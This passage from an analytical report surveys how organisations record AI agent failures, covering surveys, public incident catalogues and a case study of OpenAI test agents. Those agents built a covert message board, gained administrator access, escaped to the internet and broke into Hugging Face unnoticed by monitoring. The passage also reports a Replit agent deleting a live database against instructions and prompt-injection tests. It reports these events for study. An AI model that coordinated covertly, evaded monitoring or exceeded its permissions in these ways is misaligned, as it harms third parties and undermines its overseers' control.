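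The study deals mostly with how teams build and test agents, and its main results do not include the share that store traces or write post-mortems. They do show where material for failure records might come from. Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% had people check the agent's output. When an expert catches a wrong answer, the organisation can learn from the near miss later only if the software saves the rejection and the reason. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no standard set of test tasks with expected answers. Four of the remaining five had built theirs from existing material such as test cases, logs and support tickets. Failure records can be used in the same way. At least two teams had people review a random sample of outputs that an automated judge had rated highly.

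Most of the figures on record keeping come from companies that sell tools for it. *State of Agent Engineering* reports a survey by LangChain, which makes tracing software. *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them* (Sekuj, 2026) presents a survey by Monte Carlo, which sells monitoring software, and eCommerceNews Australia gives further results from it. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) is from Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to what. These companies benefit if customers think that other organisations already have such tools, or that no organisation has enough of them.

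| Practice | Reported share | Respondents | Survey by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can identify all AI agents in the organisation | 47% are confident of it | 306 security executives | Okta (vendor) |
| Records individual steps and tool calls | 62% of all; 71.5% of those with agents in production | 1,340 professionals, late 2025 | LangChain (vendor) |
| Can easily trace a failure from end to end | 47% of builders | Builders among 260 people at organisations with 1,000 or more employees | Monte Carlo (vendor), in Sekuj |
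| Has documented, agreed criteria for when an agent is ready | 46% of builders; 58% of leaders | The same 260 people | Monte Carlo (vendor), in Sekuj |
| Holds reviews after incidents with agents | 62% of builders; 69% of leaders | The same 260 people | Monte Carlo (vendor), in eCommerceNews Australia |

Organisations first need an inventory of their agents, because they cannot collect the logs of an agent they do not know about. Okta asked its respondents only about their confidence, and some of them may be wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), a press release from an industry association, suggests that many are. However, respondents can report an unknown agent only after somebody has found it.

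In LangChain's survey, 71.5% of respondents with agents in production have detailed tracing, while only 47% of the builders in Monte Carlo's survey can easily trace a failure. Almost half of LangChain's respondents worked at companies with fewer than 100 people, whereas Monte Carlo surveyed only large organisations. The questions also differ, since a company may log every step of every agent and still be unable to follow a request from one agent to the next. Sekuj reports that most builders have to piece together several tools and logs or trace failures with a lot of manual work. In the same survey, 62% named agents' behaviour, including their interactions with each other, as a blind spot.

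Organisations that have tracing do not always keep the traces. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) describes Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents for its customers. It keeps logs for only a limited period before new entries replace them, and it offers no searchable history or tracing across components. The shop learned of its lost accounts after four days. If its platform had kept logs for only three days, they would have been replaced before the engineer could read them. Late discovery seems to be common, since 52% of Monte Carlo's builders said they learn of failures through customers' complaints.

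The figures on post-incident reviews do not show how often teams hold the reviews, what they write down, or whether anyone consults the traces. The seven-point gap between builders and leaders could easily be due to chance in a sample of 260. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, reports a less encouraging result in its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). About 80% of the organisations it surveyed lacked mature governance for agents, which includes real-time monitoring and audit trails. Mature governance requires much more than holding some reviews, so both results could be true.

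There is less evidence on written procedures for AI failures. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls current responses to AI incidents fragmented and sometimes improvised. A data leak fits a company's existing security procedure, but there may be no clear steps for detecting, diagnosing or correcting an agent that pursues something nobody asked for. Some companies also lack the means to stop a failing agent quickly. Among the builders surveyed by Monte Carlo who felt that their organisation had deployed agents too fast, 36% could not switch off or roll back a failing agent within minutes.

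### How far the survey answers can be trusted

Survey results differ widely even on how many respondents have agents in production, a much simpler fact to establish than the quality of a post-mortem. The share was 57% in LangChain's survey but about 5% (95 of 1,837) in *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), by another vendor, Cleanlab. Both surveys are labelled 2025, so growth in adoption between them cannot explain the gap. LangChain's survey was open and probably attracted people who already build agents, and the two companies may have defined "in production" differently.

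Reported incident rates differ just as widely, and none can serve as a failure rate. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), based on about 500 organisations, reports that roughly 8% had AI-related incidents. In the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, 65% of respondents had experienced incidents related to AI agents within a year. In the Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a survey that the security vendor Zenity commissioned, nearly half reported agent-related security incidents. McKinsey surveyed people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, who may hear only about serious events, while a security team may count every agent that used a permission it should not have had.

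Results for small groups within large surveys also need careful reading. McKinsey reports that almost 60% of the organisations with incidents rated their own response as no better than satisfactory. But 8% of the 500 organisations surveyed had incidents, which is about 40, so the 60% is about two dozen organisations.

Even an honest and representative survey would only collect what organisations say about themselves. The hospitals in the chart-review studies could truthfully have said that they had an incident reporting system, but that answer would not have shown how many incidents the system missed. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which might come closer to a chart review than another questionnaire would.

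### Why the documents fall behind

Interview studies help explain why organisations keep poor records even when their staff see the value of good ones. Most of these studies concern AI development in general, but the reasons readily apply to agent teams.

Often nobody is assigned to write the documentation. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of empirical research, found many studies from 2018 to 2022 in which teams did not document their work on responsible AI, largely because they did not know that it mattered and had no incentive to do it. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* adds that practitioners may accept that documentation is worth doing and still put it last if the organisation does not reward it. At the shop, the engineer's manager will notice whether the 400 accounts have been restored but may never ask for the page explaining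 how they disappeared.

Policies alone are unlikely to change this. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, yet 59% named knowledge gaps as an obstacle to putting responsible AI into practice and 48% named budgets. A named owner might help more. McKinsey scored organisations on how developed their responsible-AI practices were, and those with clear ownership averaged 2.6, against 1.8 for those without. However, well-run companies may also simply be more likely to appoint an owner.

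People tend to write things down after the fact, if at all. The undated blog post *Engineering teams' informal failure banks* describes teams in which each engineer remembers the odd behaviour of a different system. Colleagues call the right person when the symptoms look familiar, which works until that person is on holiday or has left. The post is one practitioner's opinion, but the field study by Passi and Jackson, which the 2026 review cites, found something similar. Teams had not documented why they chose particular measures of success, and later struggled to interpret the results and explain what the model had done. If an agent team's failure is written up a week late, someone may already have edited the prompt that caused it.

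*TechOps* (2025) offers templates for the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires, and tested them with practitioners. Seven participants worried that templates covering the whole life of an AI system would overwhelm someone who works on one part of it. Three of the seven also wanted to be sure that the templates would fit into their organisation's existing work, and some responses raised the need to avoid duplicate information. Several participants found these templates easier than older ones because they were closer to the code and less abstract. The 2026 review reports a related worry among practitioners, that people fill in documentation to satisfy a rule and stop using it to think about the system.

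AI systems also change faster than people update the documents. Software can record the model version and the list of tools automatically, but somebody has to write down what the agent is supposed to do, which risks the company has accepted, and why. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* warns that the parts people write may be the most important for managing risk and also the first to go out of date. Changes of model make the problem worse. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that run old models alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent. In such a company, a document that describes only one model may be accurate for only some of the agents.

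Finally, organisations may record a failure but file it as something else. Ugochukwu (2026), in *The Documentation Crisis Nobody Sees*, argues that most organisations have no category for an agent's action as the first cause of an incident, so they record the incident as a data-quality issue or a workflow anomaly. He offers no count to support this, but it is easy to see how it happens. The shop's help desk would open a ticket for lost customer data, an engineer would restore the accounts from a backup, and the ticket would be closed as a database problem. A year later, a search for failures of the agent team would miss it. The shop could avoid much of this by adding a question to the ticket about whether an agent took any of the actions involved. Staff could answer that more easily than a question about the cause, and the answer would be enough to find the ticket again.

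The 2026 review also cites a more encouraging study, in which practitioners increasingly documented incidents that users had reported to them. A user's complaint comes with a date, a description and someone waiting for an answer, which may be why practitioners write it down when they neglect other records.

### Krafton's incident platform

Some companies do keep disciplined records. Krafton, the South Korean publisher of the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, has spent nine years refining how it handles software incidents, and one of its engineers, Junghun Kim, described the results in June 2026. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Krafton moved from five monitoring tools to one, but Kim thought that changes in how its teams handled incidents had mattered more. Its system records who owns each piece of code and how severe an incident is. AI tools help find causes and draft post-mortems and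 instructions for known problems. People still make the decisions, because Kim thinks the risk of an AI tool doing something wrong and irreversible is too high.

Kim said the average time to detect an incident had fallen from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and the average time to repair one from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. Krafton had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 so far in 2026. If the 2026 count runs to 10 June, the day of the talk, that is a rate of about 54 a year, roughly half the 2024 total.

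These are Krafton's own figures, which Kim presented at a conference held by Datadog, Krafton's supplier of monitoring software. They cover general software incidents, and agent failures may be much harder to notice. The average detection time includes only incidents that somebody detected, and at 1.6 minutes it suggests that nearly all of these set off an alarm. One more incident like the shop's, which went unnoticed for four days, would have raised the average to almost four hours.

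## Public catalogues of agent failures: what they hold and what they lack

Records like Krafton's usually stay inside the company, so outsiders who want to know how agents fail depend on public catalogues. The editors of these catalogues work from news stories, security bulletins, court papers and whatever companies choose to publish. The older catalogues cover all kinds of AI, but security vendors and researchers have more recently built several that cover only agents.

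### The general catalogues

Editors at the AI Incident Database distinguish reports from incidents. A report is a piece of evidence, usually a news article, and an incident is the editors' account of one event, with all the reports on it attached. If ten newspapers wrote about the online shop's lost accounts, the database would gain ten reports but only one incident. By September 2026, the numbering on the database's front page had reached 1,697 for incidents and 7,977 for reports. These are identifiers rather than counts, so the totals may be somewhat lower.

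Recent entries on that page included two police officers who misused licence-plate readers, a medical transcription tool that invented a patient's drug use, and a man who made fake nude images of a neighbour. A local station had reported one of the police cases in October 2022, almost four years before it appeared among the new entries. The AI Incident Database also adds to its rules for accepting reports as new cases come up, because nobody has settled what counts as AI. A rise in entries from one year to the next may therefore be partly due to the editors' decisions about what to include.

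The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) relies much more on software. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those that describe the same event. AIM then selects the groups about AI incidents or hazards. One entry, the OECD's *Studies Warn of Security and Transparency Risks in AI Agents* (2026), covers research that found few safety disclosures for agents. An AI-generated note classifies it as a hazard, although no particular agent had failed.

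AIM's method also changed in November 2024, so a graph that spans that date combines two methods. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier method, which included a score for how positive or negative the first five sentences of an article sounded. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts AIM's data into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares are useful for studying what journalists write about, but a theme's share can fall while the harm continues.

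The AIAAIC Repository began in June 2019 as a private project on reputational risk and became an open public resource, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. People select its entries by hand and include controversies as well as incidents. Turri and Dzombak counted more than 850 entries in 2022 and over 60 organisations that used them. The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and relabels them by cause, domain and severity. Any event missing from the database will also be missing from the tracker, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

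Consultancies cite these catalogues as evidence of risk. *When AI Acts Alone* (2025), a press release from the Boston Consulting Group, states that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 21% from 2024 to 2025, and that this shows the risks are "not theoretical". One well-documented incident would be enough to show that, and the 21% rise adds little because it has no denominator and depends partly on how interested journalists are in AI failures.

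### What the general catalogues leave blank

Turri and Dzombak (2022) compared the fields of three databases: the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and *Where in the World is AI?*, a map of helpful and harmful AI systems. All three recorded the place and the sector, and the map also gave latitude and longitude. They concluded that the databases failed to capture critical information about the causes of harm, its effects and the response to it. An entry on the online shop could have named its town, but there was no obvious place to record that the reviewer never saw the original request, or what the shop changed afterwards.

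The databases have improved since then. The AI Incident Database now has optional labels for probable causes of failure and for autonomy, but optional labels tend to cover only some entries. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that 214 incidents had labels from a scheme for classifying harm when the database held more than 750. Kumar and colleagues compared the four general catalogues and found that none requires an account of how an agent failed, including which tools it could use and whether a safeguard worked. They were arguing for their own registry, but their description matches the fields that Turri and Dzombak listed.

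Adding fields would only partly solve the problem, because editors can fill them only from published information. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which draws on the AI Incident Database, cites several critics who think media reports contain too little information for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. It also points out that these databases have no equivalent of aviation's investigators. A journalist who writes about the shop will probably speak to angry customers and receive a short statement from the company, but the trace will stay with the company.

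In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, a talk at a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, Turri (2026) therefore proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight, where investigators could check first-hand reports. She also suggested linking incident reports to government registries of AI systems, which record a system's purpose, inputs, outputs and owner before an incident occurs. For an agent team, the link would help only if someone updated the registry whenever the model or prompts changed.

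### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry (AIR) is meant to record the details that the general catalogues leave optional. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates by searching 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, vendors' disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. Software flagged likely duplicates by comparing identifiers, quotations, dates and titles, and a curator decided each case. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026.

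Each record in the registry needs at least one source that somebody has retrieved and a word-for-word quotation that establishes the event. Another 52 leads failed this test and are listed separately, outside all the statistics. The curators preferred original sources, but 30 records rest on secondary reports and carry a lower confidence label. The rule guards against rumours and invented cases but not against errors in the source, since a quotation proves only that somebody made the claim.

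Each record has one of four disclosure classes, which describe how the event came to light. A separate field states whether a real party suffered consequences. For example, AIR records realised harm for a July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. AIR records this as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

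| Disclosure class | What it covers | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wild | Attacks or attempts that somebody observed | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | Failures that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Weaknesses in a product that the finder or vendor reported | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Failures that researchers produced themselves | 86 | 3 |

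Each record also has one of four causal roles. The agent acted in 380 records. The AI system was the target in 69, and in 36 a person acted on its output, as when an employee runs a faulty command that a chatbot suggested. In the remaining two records, somebody only elicited a response from the system. Separating these roles keeps incidents such as a theft of data from an AI company out of the count of agents' actions.

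The shop's deletion would fit the scheme fairly well, as a safety failure with realised harm in which the agent acted. AIR also labels each record with the relevant risks from a list of ten by OWASP, a software security organisation. The label "insecure inter-agent communication" applies only if a message between agents was injected, forged, replayed, intercepted or altered. The shop's planner wrote the wrong message itself, so the better label would be "cascading failures", which covers faults that spread from one agent to others. But a reader who searched only for communication problems would miss the case.

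### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Kumar and colleagues focus on the 336 records in which a generative system, such as an LLM agent, acted. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm. This percentage applies only to published records. It doesn't show how often agents' runs or failures cause harm, because nobody knows how many runs or unpublished failures there were.

The 24% figure mostly reflects the mix of records among the 336. Adding up the paper's breakdown by class and autonomy gives 242 records of disclosed weaknesses and research demonstrations, of which only three (about 1%) involved harm. The other 94 are attacks in the wild and safety failures, and 78 of them (83%) involved harm. The overall share therefore depends on how much security researchers publish. If they published another 336 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to 12% without any change in the agents that companies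 use.

A few publishers strongly affect the share of records that involve harm. One security research site, embracethered.com, was the first source for 75 of the 336 records, and none of the 75 involved harm. Without that site, the share rises from 24% to 31%. Without the ten largest sources, it is 67 of 166, or 40%. Kumar and colleagues use this calculation only to show how much the share depends on who publishes. They do not offer the 40% as a better estimate, because the remaining sources are no more representative than the ones they removed. The usual statistical interval around the 24% runs from 20% to 29%. When Kumar and colleagues treated all records from the same site as a block, the interval widened to 15–38%, and even that describes only the collection.

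The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Realised harm appears in 8% of records about assistants, 8% for agents that need approval before acting, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. These differences may come from the mix of record classes in each group rather than from approval steps preventing harm. Only two of the 25 records on approval-gated agents are attacks in the wild or safety failures, compared with 33 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every group had the same mix of classes, the steep rise disappeared. The shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, although some of the groups are too small for these figures to mean much either.

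A failure enters a catalogue like AIR only after someone notices it, someone publishes it, and an editor finds the publication. Each step favours some failures over others. Staff are more likely to notice a deleted database than a slightly wrong report. Companies with established disclosure programmes publish more, and journalists prefer well-known products. AIR's curators searched in English, and for some events elsewhere they relied on English summaries from the AI Incident Database. NASA warns of similar distortions in the aviation reports it collects, although pilots send these directly to NASA.

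### Failures that no attacker caused

None of AIR's 92 safety failures involved an attacker, and 87 of them (95%) caused real harm. They include destructive commands, unrequested publications, and incorrect movements by physical machines. These cases show that agents can do damage without being attacked, but the 95% figure is weak evidence of how dangerous such failures are, because harmless ones rarely make the news.

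Many tests of agent security could not detect these failures. Kumar and colleagues examined InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases made by combining 17 tools with 62 attacks. Each case hides an attacker's instructions in the result of a tool call and tests whether the agent obeys them. An agent could pass all 1,054 and still delete a database because it misunderstood an honest request. The cases also fit only three of AIR's twelve kinds of system (workplace assistants, browser agents and coding agents) and do not fit multi-agent systems.

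InjecAgent was designed to test one kind of attack, so its narrow scope is reasonable, but it is less reasonable for a company to use only such tests. Kumar and colleagues recommend varying the workload, the state of the files, the agent's permissions and the means of recovery to cover failures that involve no attacker. The shop could give its team of agents an ambiguous request and access to a copy of the live database, then see what they delete.

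However, only 38 of the 92 records concern a generative system that acted, according to the paper's breakdown, and 34 of those involved harm. Nearly half of the 92 appear to concern physical machines without generative AI, which the registry also covers. Someone who designs tests for LLM agents therefore has a few dozen relevant cases, which is enough for ideas but too few to show which mechanisms matter most.

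US agencies have also started to treat such events separately. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, describes voluntary guidance of 16 October 2026 that defines a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches its limits without direction from an operator or attacker. The article also reports that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs. This figure has a denominator, which catalogue figures lack, but it cannot serve as a failure rate for ordinary products because the testers had given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards.

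### Missing fields and a single curator

For 390 of AIR's 487 records, the sources contain no information on what happened to any safeguard, such as an approval step or a filter. The field for the tools an agent could access is "unknown" in all 487. Information on the agent's authority, on whether anyone could reverse the damage, and on the money lost was also too sparse to analyse. An engineer would need these facts to decide whether the same thing could happen at another company. Marking them as unknown is much better than guessing, and it stops readers from taking a source's omission of safeguards as proof that none existed.

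Even complete entries would not show which safeguards work, because AIR has no way to count the agents that run with or without each one. When an approval step stops a dangerous script, there is usually nothing to report, so the catalogue misses most of these successes.

A single curator assigned or settled every label. A second person then checked every record but could see the existing labels, and people tend to accept an answer they have already been shown. Kumar and colleagues therefore report no figure for how often two people would independently agree. They mark 113 causal roles as debatable. As labelled, 33% of the records in which an agent acted are harmful cases, but that share could be from 27% to 42% depending on how the debatable roles are resolved.

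Kumar and colleagues also state that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in what the registry collects and how it labels events. They planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running in September 2026. Even so, their paper is more cautious than the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*. The website suggests that researchers can use the data to "measure trends", while the paper warns that changes over time reflect what people disclosed. The website also acknowledges that "counts track who publishes, not who gets attacked".

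### Manifold's ledger and other counts

Manifold Security, another vendor, keeps a ledger of public reports about agents that took harmful actions their operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger had 59 incidents as of 30 October 2026, dating from July 2025 to September 2026. Companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of them (about 14) and the exact model and version in 12% (about seven).

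The median time from an agent's first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. One executive told IT Brew that this "might as well be two years", though he accepted that a company may need time to close a weakness first. The real delay is probably longer, because the ledger can include only incidents that companies have disclosed, which leaves out the slowest cases and those never disclosed. The figures come from a vendor, Manifold, and depend on its judgement of what "fully disclosed" means, so the percentages are best read as rough.

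Other catalogues of agent failures give totals from 30 to more than 1,600. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* cites the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database, and Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, cites the Loss of Control Observatory. Two more security vendors present counts, Cyera in *Agent-Inflicted Damage* and PointGuard AI (2026) in a press release. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, publishes *Documented AI Agent Incidents*.

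| Catalogue | Entries | What counts as an entry | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Agentic Incidents Database | 30 since 2022 | Incidents with autonomous agents | ITWeb |
| METR's catalogue | 44 | Actions clearly against the user's intention | METR |
| Manifold's ledger (vendor) | 59 | Harmful actions the operator did not intend | IT Brew |
| PointGuard AI's tracker (vendor) | Nearly 80 by February 2026 | Significant security incidents related to AI | PointGuard AI |
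| Cyera's collection (vendor) | 188 | Damage by agents without an attacker | Cyera |
| Agent Incident Registry (vendor) | 487 | Events, attack campaigns and weaknesses, including demonstrations | Kumar and colleagues |
| Loss of Control Observatory | Over 1,600 in 2026 | Public posts on X about AI systems acting against users' intentions | Banyan Hill |

Different definitions explain much of the spread in totals. Cyera counts twice as many attacker-free cases as AIR, but both totals could be correct. Totals also depend on what each catalogue counts as one incident. ITWeb mentions 53 cases in which OpenAI's agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. One catalogue could list these as 53 incidents and another as a single disclosure. A single entry would fit AIR's rule that a campaign or coordinated advisory gets one record.

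Some figures are also carelessly reported. PointGuard AI's press release of 18 February 2026 claims that more than half of its incidents occurred in the first 90 days of 2026, although only 49 of those days had passed. By contrast, Banyan Hill's newsletter reports that the Observatory's monthly count nearly doubled between June and July, to over 300, but cautions against reading this as a doubled failure rate.

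### Using the catalogues

Ranking vendors by their number of entries would penalize those that publish the most and favor those that publish nothing. Of METR's 44 incidents, 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This sevenfold difference does not show that Anthropic's agents misbehave more often than OpenAI's, because Anthropic may simply have described more cases in sufficient detail. METR also warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

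The catalogues are more useful for finding out whether a particular thing has happened before. The AI Incident Database advises comparing what each system was meant to do, and calls matching by tool or vendor the least reliable approach. A popular model accumulates incidents from many unrelated uses, and the most relevant case may involve a different model. An engineer at the online shop should therefore look for agents that changed live data during routine maintenance, rather than search for the model's name, and would find the Replit case. This takes some reading, because people rarely write incident reports with such comparisons in mind.

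The engineer could also turn a case of this kind into a test by copying the shop's database, telling the agents not to change anything in the copy, and repeatedly giving them a task likely to lead them to change it anyway. This would give the shop an estimated failure rate for that task under its own prompts and permissions. The shop could then add an approval step and rerun the test to see whether the step helps. One well-described case is enough to suggest such a test, even if the rest of the catalogue is unrepresentative.

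## Case reports: reconstructing what groups of agents did

Investigators who can read the traces and question the staff can learn much more than the editors of a public catalogue, including how an organisation lost track of its agents. The best-documented case so far is from July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a model-sharing website.

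These agents were in an internal evaluation and had no customers. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what its models could do, and most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Few companies that deploy agents will face anything on this scale. The case is useful here because people outside OpenAI read the agents' traces, and because OpenAI published a dated account of what its staff had noticed beforehand.

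### What OpenAI's staff noticed

The evaluation, ExploitGym, tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI gave each agent its own task and its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct access to the internet. The agents were not supposed to communicate, but they all fetched software from the same internal package store, Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in earlier training runs had started leaving each other notes in the store. In the first note, on 12 May, an agent asked for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own. Although nobody had set the agents up as a team, they had become one, because they now shared messages as well as tools.

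Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The technical report does not state what the team wrote down or whom it told.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had gained administrator access to the store the day before, but the responders apparently did not discover this.

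Late on 4 July, the agents used the store so heavily that it crashed. Responders investigated on 5 July, found the administrator access and took the store offline. Over the next day they withdrew the shared password, blocked the weakness the agents had exploited and reported it to JFrog, the company that makes the store. OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know that the message board existed or how significant the agents' communication was. Yet responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

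OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for the public, explains that rebuilding the store happened to clear the message board. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had regained access to the internet and started a new board.

The repair failed partly because it treated the event as a weakness in the store. OpenAI had trained the research prototype during the weeks the first board existed, and now thinks this training reinforced the habit of looking for such channels. A record headed "package store compromised" would lead readers to fix the store, whereas "agents communicating without permission" might have led them to examine the model's training and the other services the agents shared. Ugochukwu's complaint that organisations file agents' failures under older headings seems to apply here, even at a company that builds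 agents.

From 11 to 13 July, agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and copied private data and code. OpenAI did not notice. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

The alert that finally led to the discovery came on 19 July and concerned a different incident, an attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, responders following up this alert found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store. The two companies identified the culprit by comparing records.

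### Delays, and what caused them

The table gives dates for four events in the case. The dates of 5 August refer to a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, where OpenAI's staff first described the message board in public, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Event | When it happened | When OpenAI's staff noticed | When outsiders learned of it | What delayed a response |
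|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages through the package store | From 12 May | Late May (one team); 27 June (responders) | 5 August | Staff did not pass the observation on |
| Agents gain administrator access to the store | 26 June | 5 July | 6 July (JFrog) | Nobody found the evidence until the store crashed |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | Nobody was reading the traces |
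| Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | By 5 August | Little; an alert came the same day |

None of these delays happened because records were missing. The agents openly described their actions in their reasoning text, and OpenAI had the transcripts. But its automatic monitoring of reasoning text had concentrated on agents that write code for OpenAI's staff, and covered research runs less. In the message board case, people had read the evidence and understood part of it, but their knowledge did not reach the leaders who needed it on 5 July.

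OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for. Even an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and on 27 June the on-call staff had an alert, a correct explanation of it and a chance to stop the run.

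### OpenAI's new escalation rules

After the incident, OpenAI extended the monitoring of reasoning text and actions to training runs and evaluations of its most advanced models. Three rules now govern the alerts:

- The monitoring system notifies security and research staff. The target is 30 minutes from the time when the worrying activity comes to light.
- The most severe alerts, such as one for breaking through a critical security boundary, page somebody at any hour of the day. That person may end the experiment.
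- If the teams that receive the page cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI is still working on other parts of the plan. It wants software that ends an evaluation when nobody answers a page, and tools that can stop all evaluations of a given type at once. It is also drawing up a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, with a severity level for each. Another document will specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify other companies or approve a restart.

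Under the 30-minute rule, staff would need a reason to let a run continue, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed one to stop it. How much this helps depends on what counts as a false alert. Staff who run hacking tests expect agents to scan networks, so they could in good faith dismiss an alert about a scan as normal. The list of behaviours should make that harder once OpenAI finishes it.

The published plan covers who receives an alert and who may stop a run, but it does not mention recording why staff let a run continue. Such a record would have been useful on 5 July. Even two sentences ("agents are using the package store to exchange messages; we judged this harmless") would have been enough for the next responders to learn that the board existed, if they could find the note by searching for the store's name.

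A smaller company could copy some of this cheaply. The online shop could have protected nearly all of the 400 customers with a rule that stops an agent's script if it deletes more than a few records and nobody approves the deletions within half an hour.

### How outsiders reconstructed the events

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three two-day visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

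The researchers worked from two sets of records. The first was a copy of the message board with about 1.2 million entries, most of them pieces of files that agents had cut up to fit. Reassembled, the entries came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The second was about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run and including its reasoning text. Many of these ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

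Wijk and colleagues needed three visits to get this far. On the first, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's systems. To check whether the transcripts were complete, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the researchers could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and concluded that the selected transcripts contained about 30% of the relevant activity.

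For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search to find every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July in which the agent had accessed the message board. The researchers then sampled another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and identified probable authors for six more. From this they estimate that their transcripts cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The sample alone is compatible with coverage from about 86% to 97%.

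This resembled the chart reviews in hospitals, with the message board as an independent source for checking the transcripts. It also shows the danger of choosing traces because they resemble a known failure. The first selection looked relevant but left out most of what had happened, and the researchers could not have measured the gap without the board. A company whose agents communicate only through logged messages could run the same check by sampling messages at random from the receiving agents' logs and looking for them in the senders' logs.

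Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free of charge. That is roughly $300 per transcript, not counting working time. Nearly all of it went on AI agents that read and classified the transcripts. The figure is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary failure, because an engineer could read the shop's trace in an hour. But it suggests that most deployers could not afford a full reconstruction of a large event unless the developer paid for it.

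### Missing times, gaps and unreliable analysts

The transcripts recorded roughly when each run began and ended, but not when the agent took each action. OpenAI told the researchers that it could not reconstruct these timestamps with the time and computing power available. Without them, nobody can put the actions of 1,200 agents in order, which is often necessary to work out which agent caused what.

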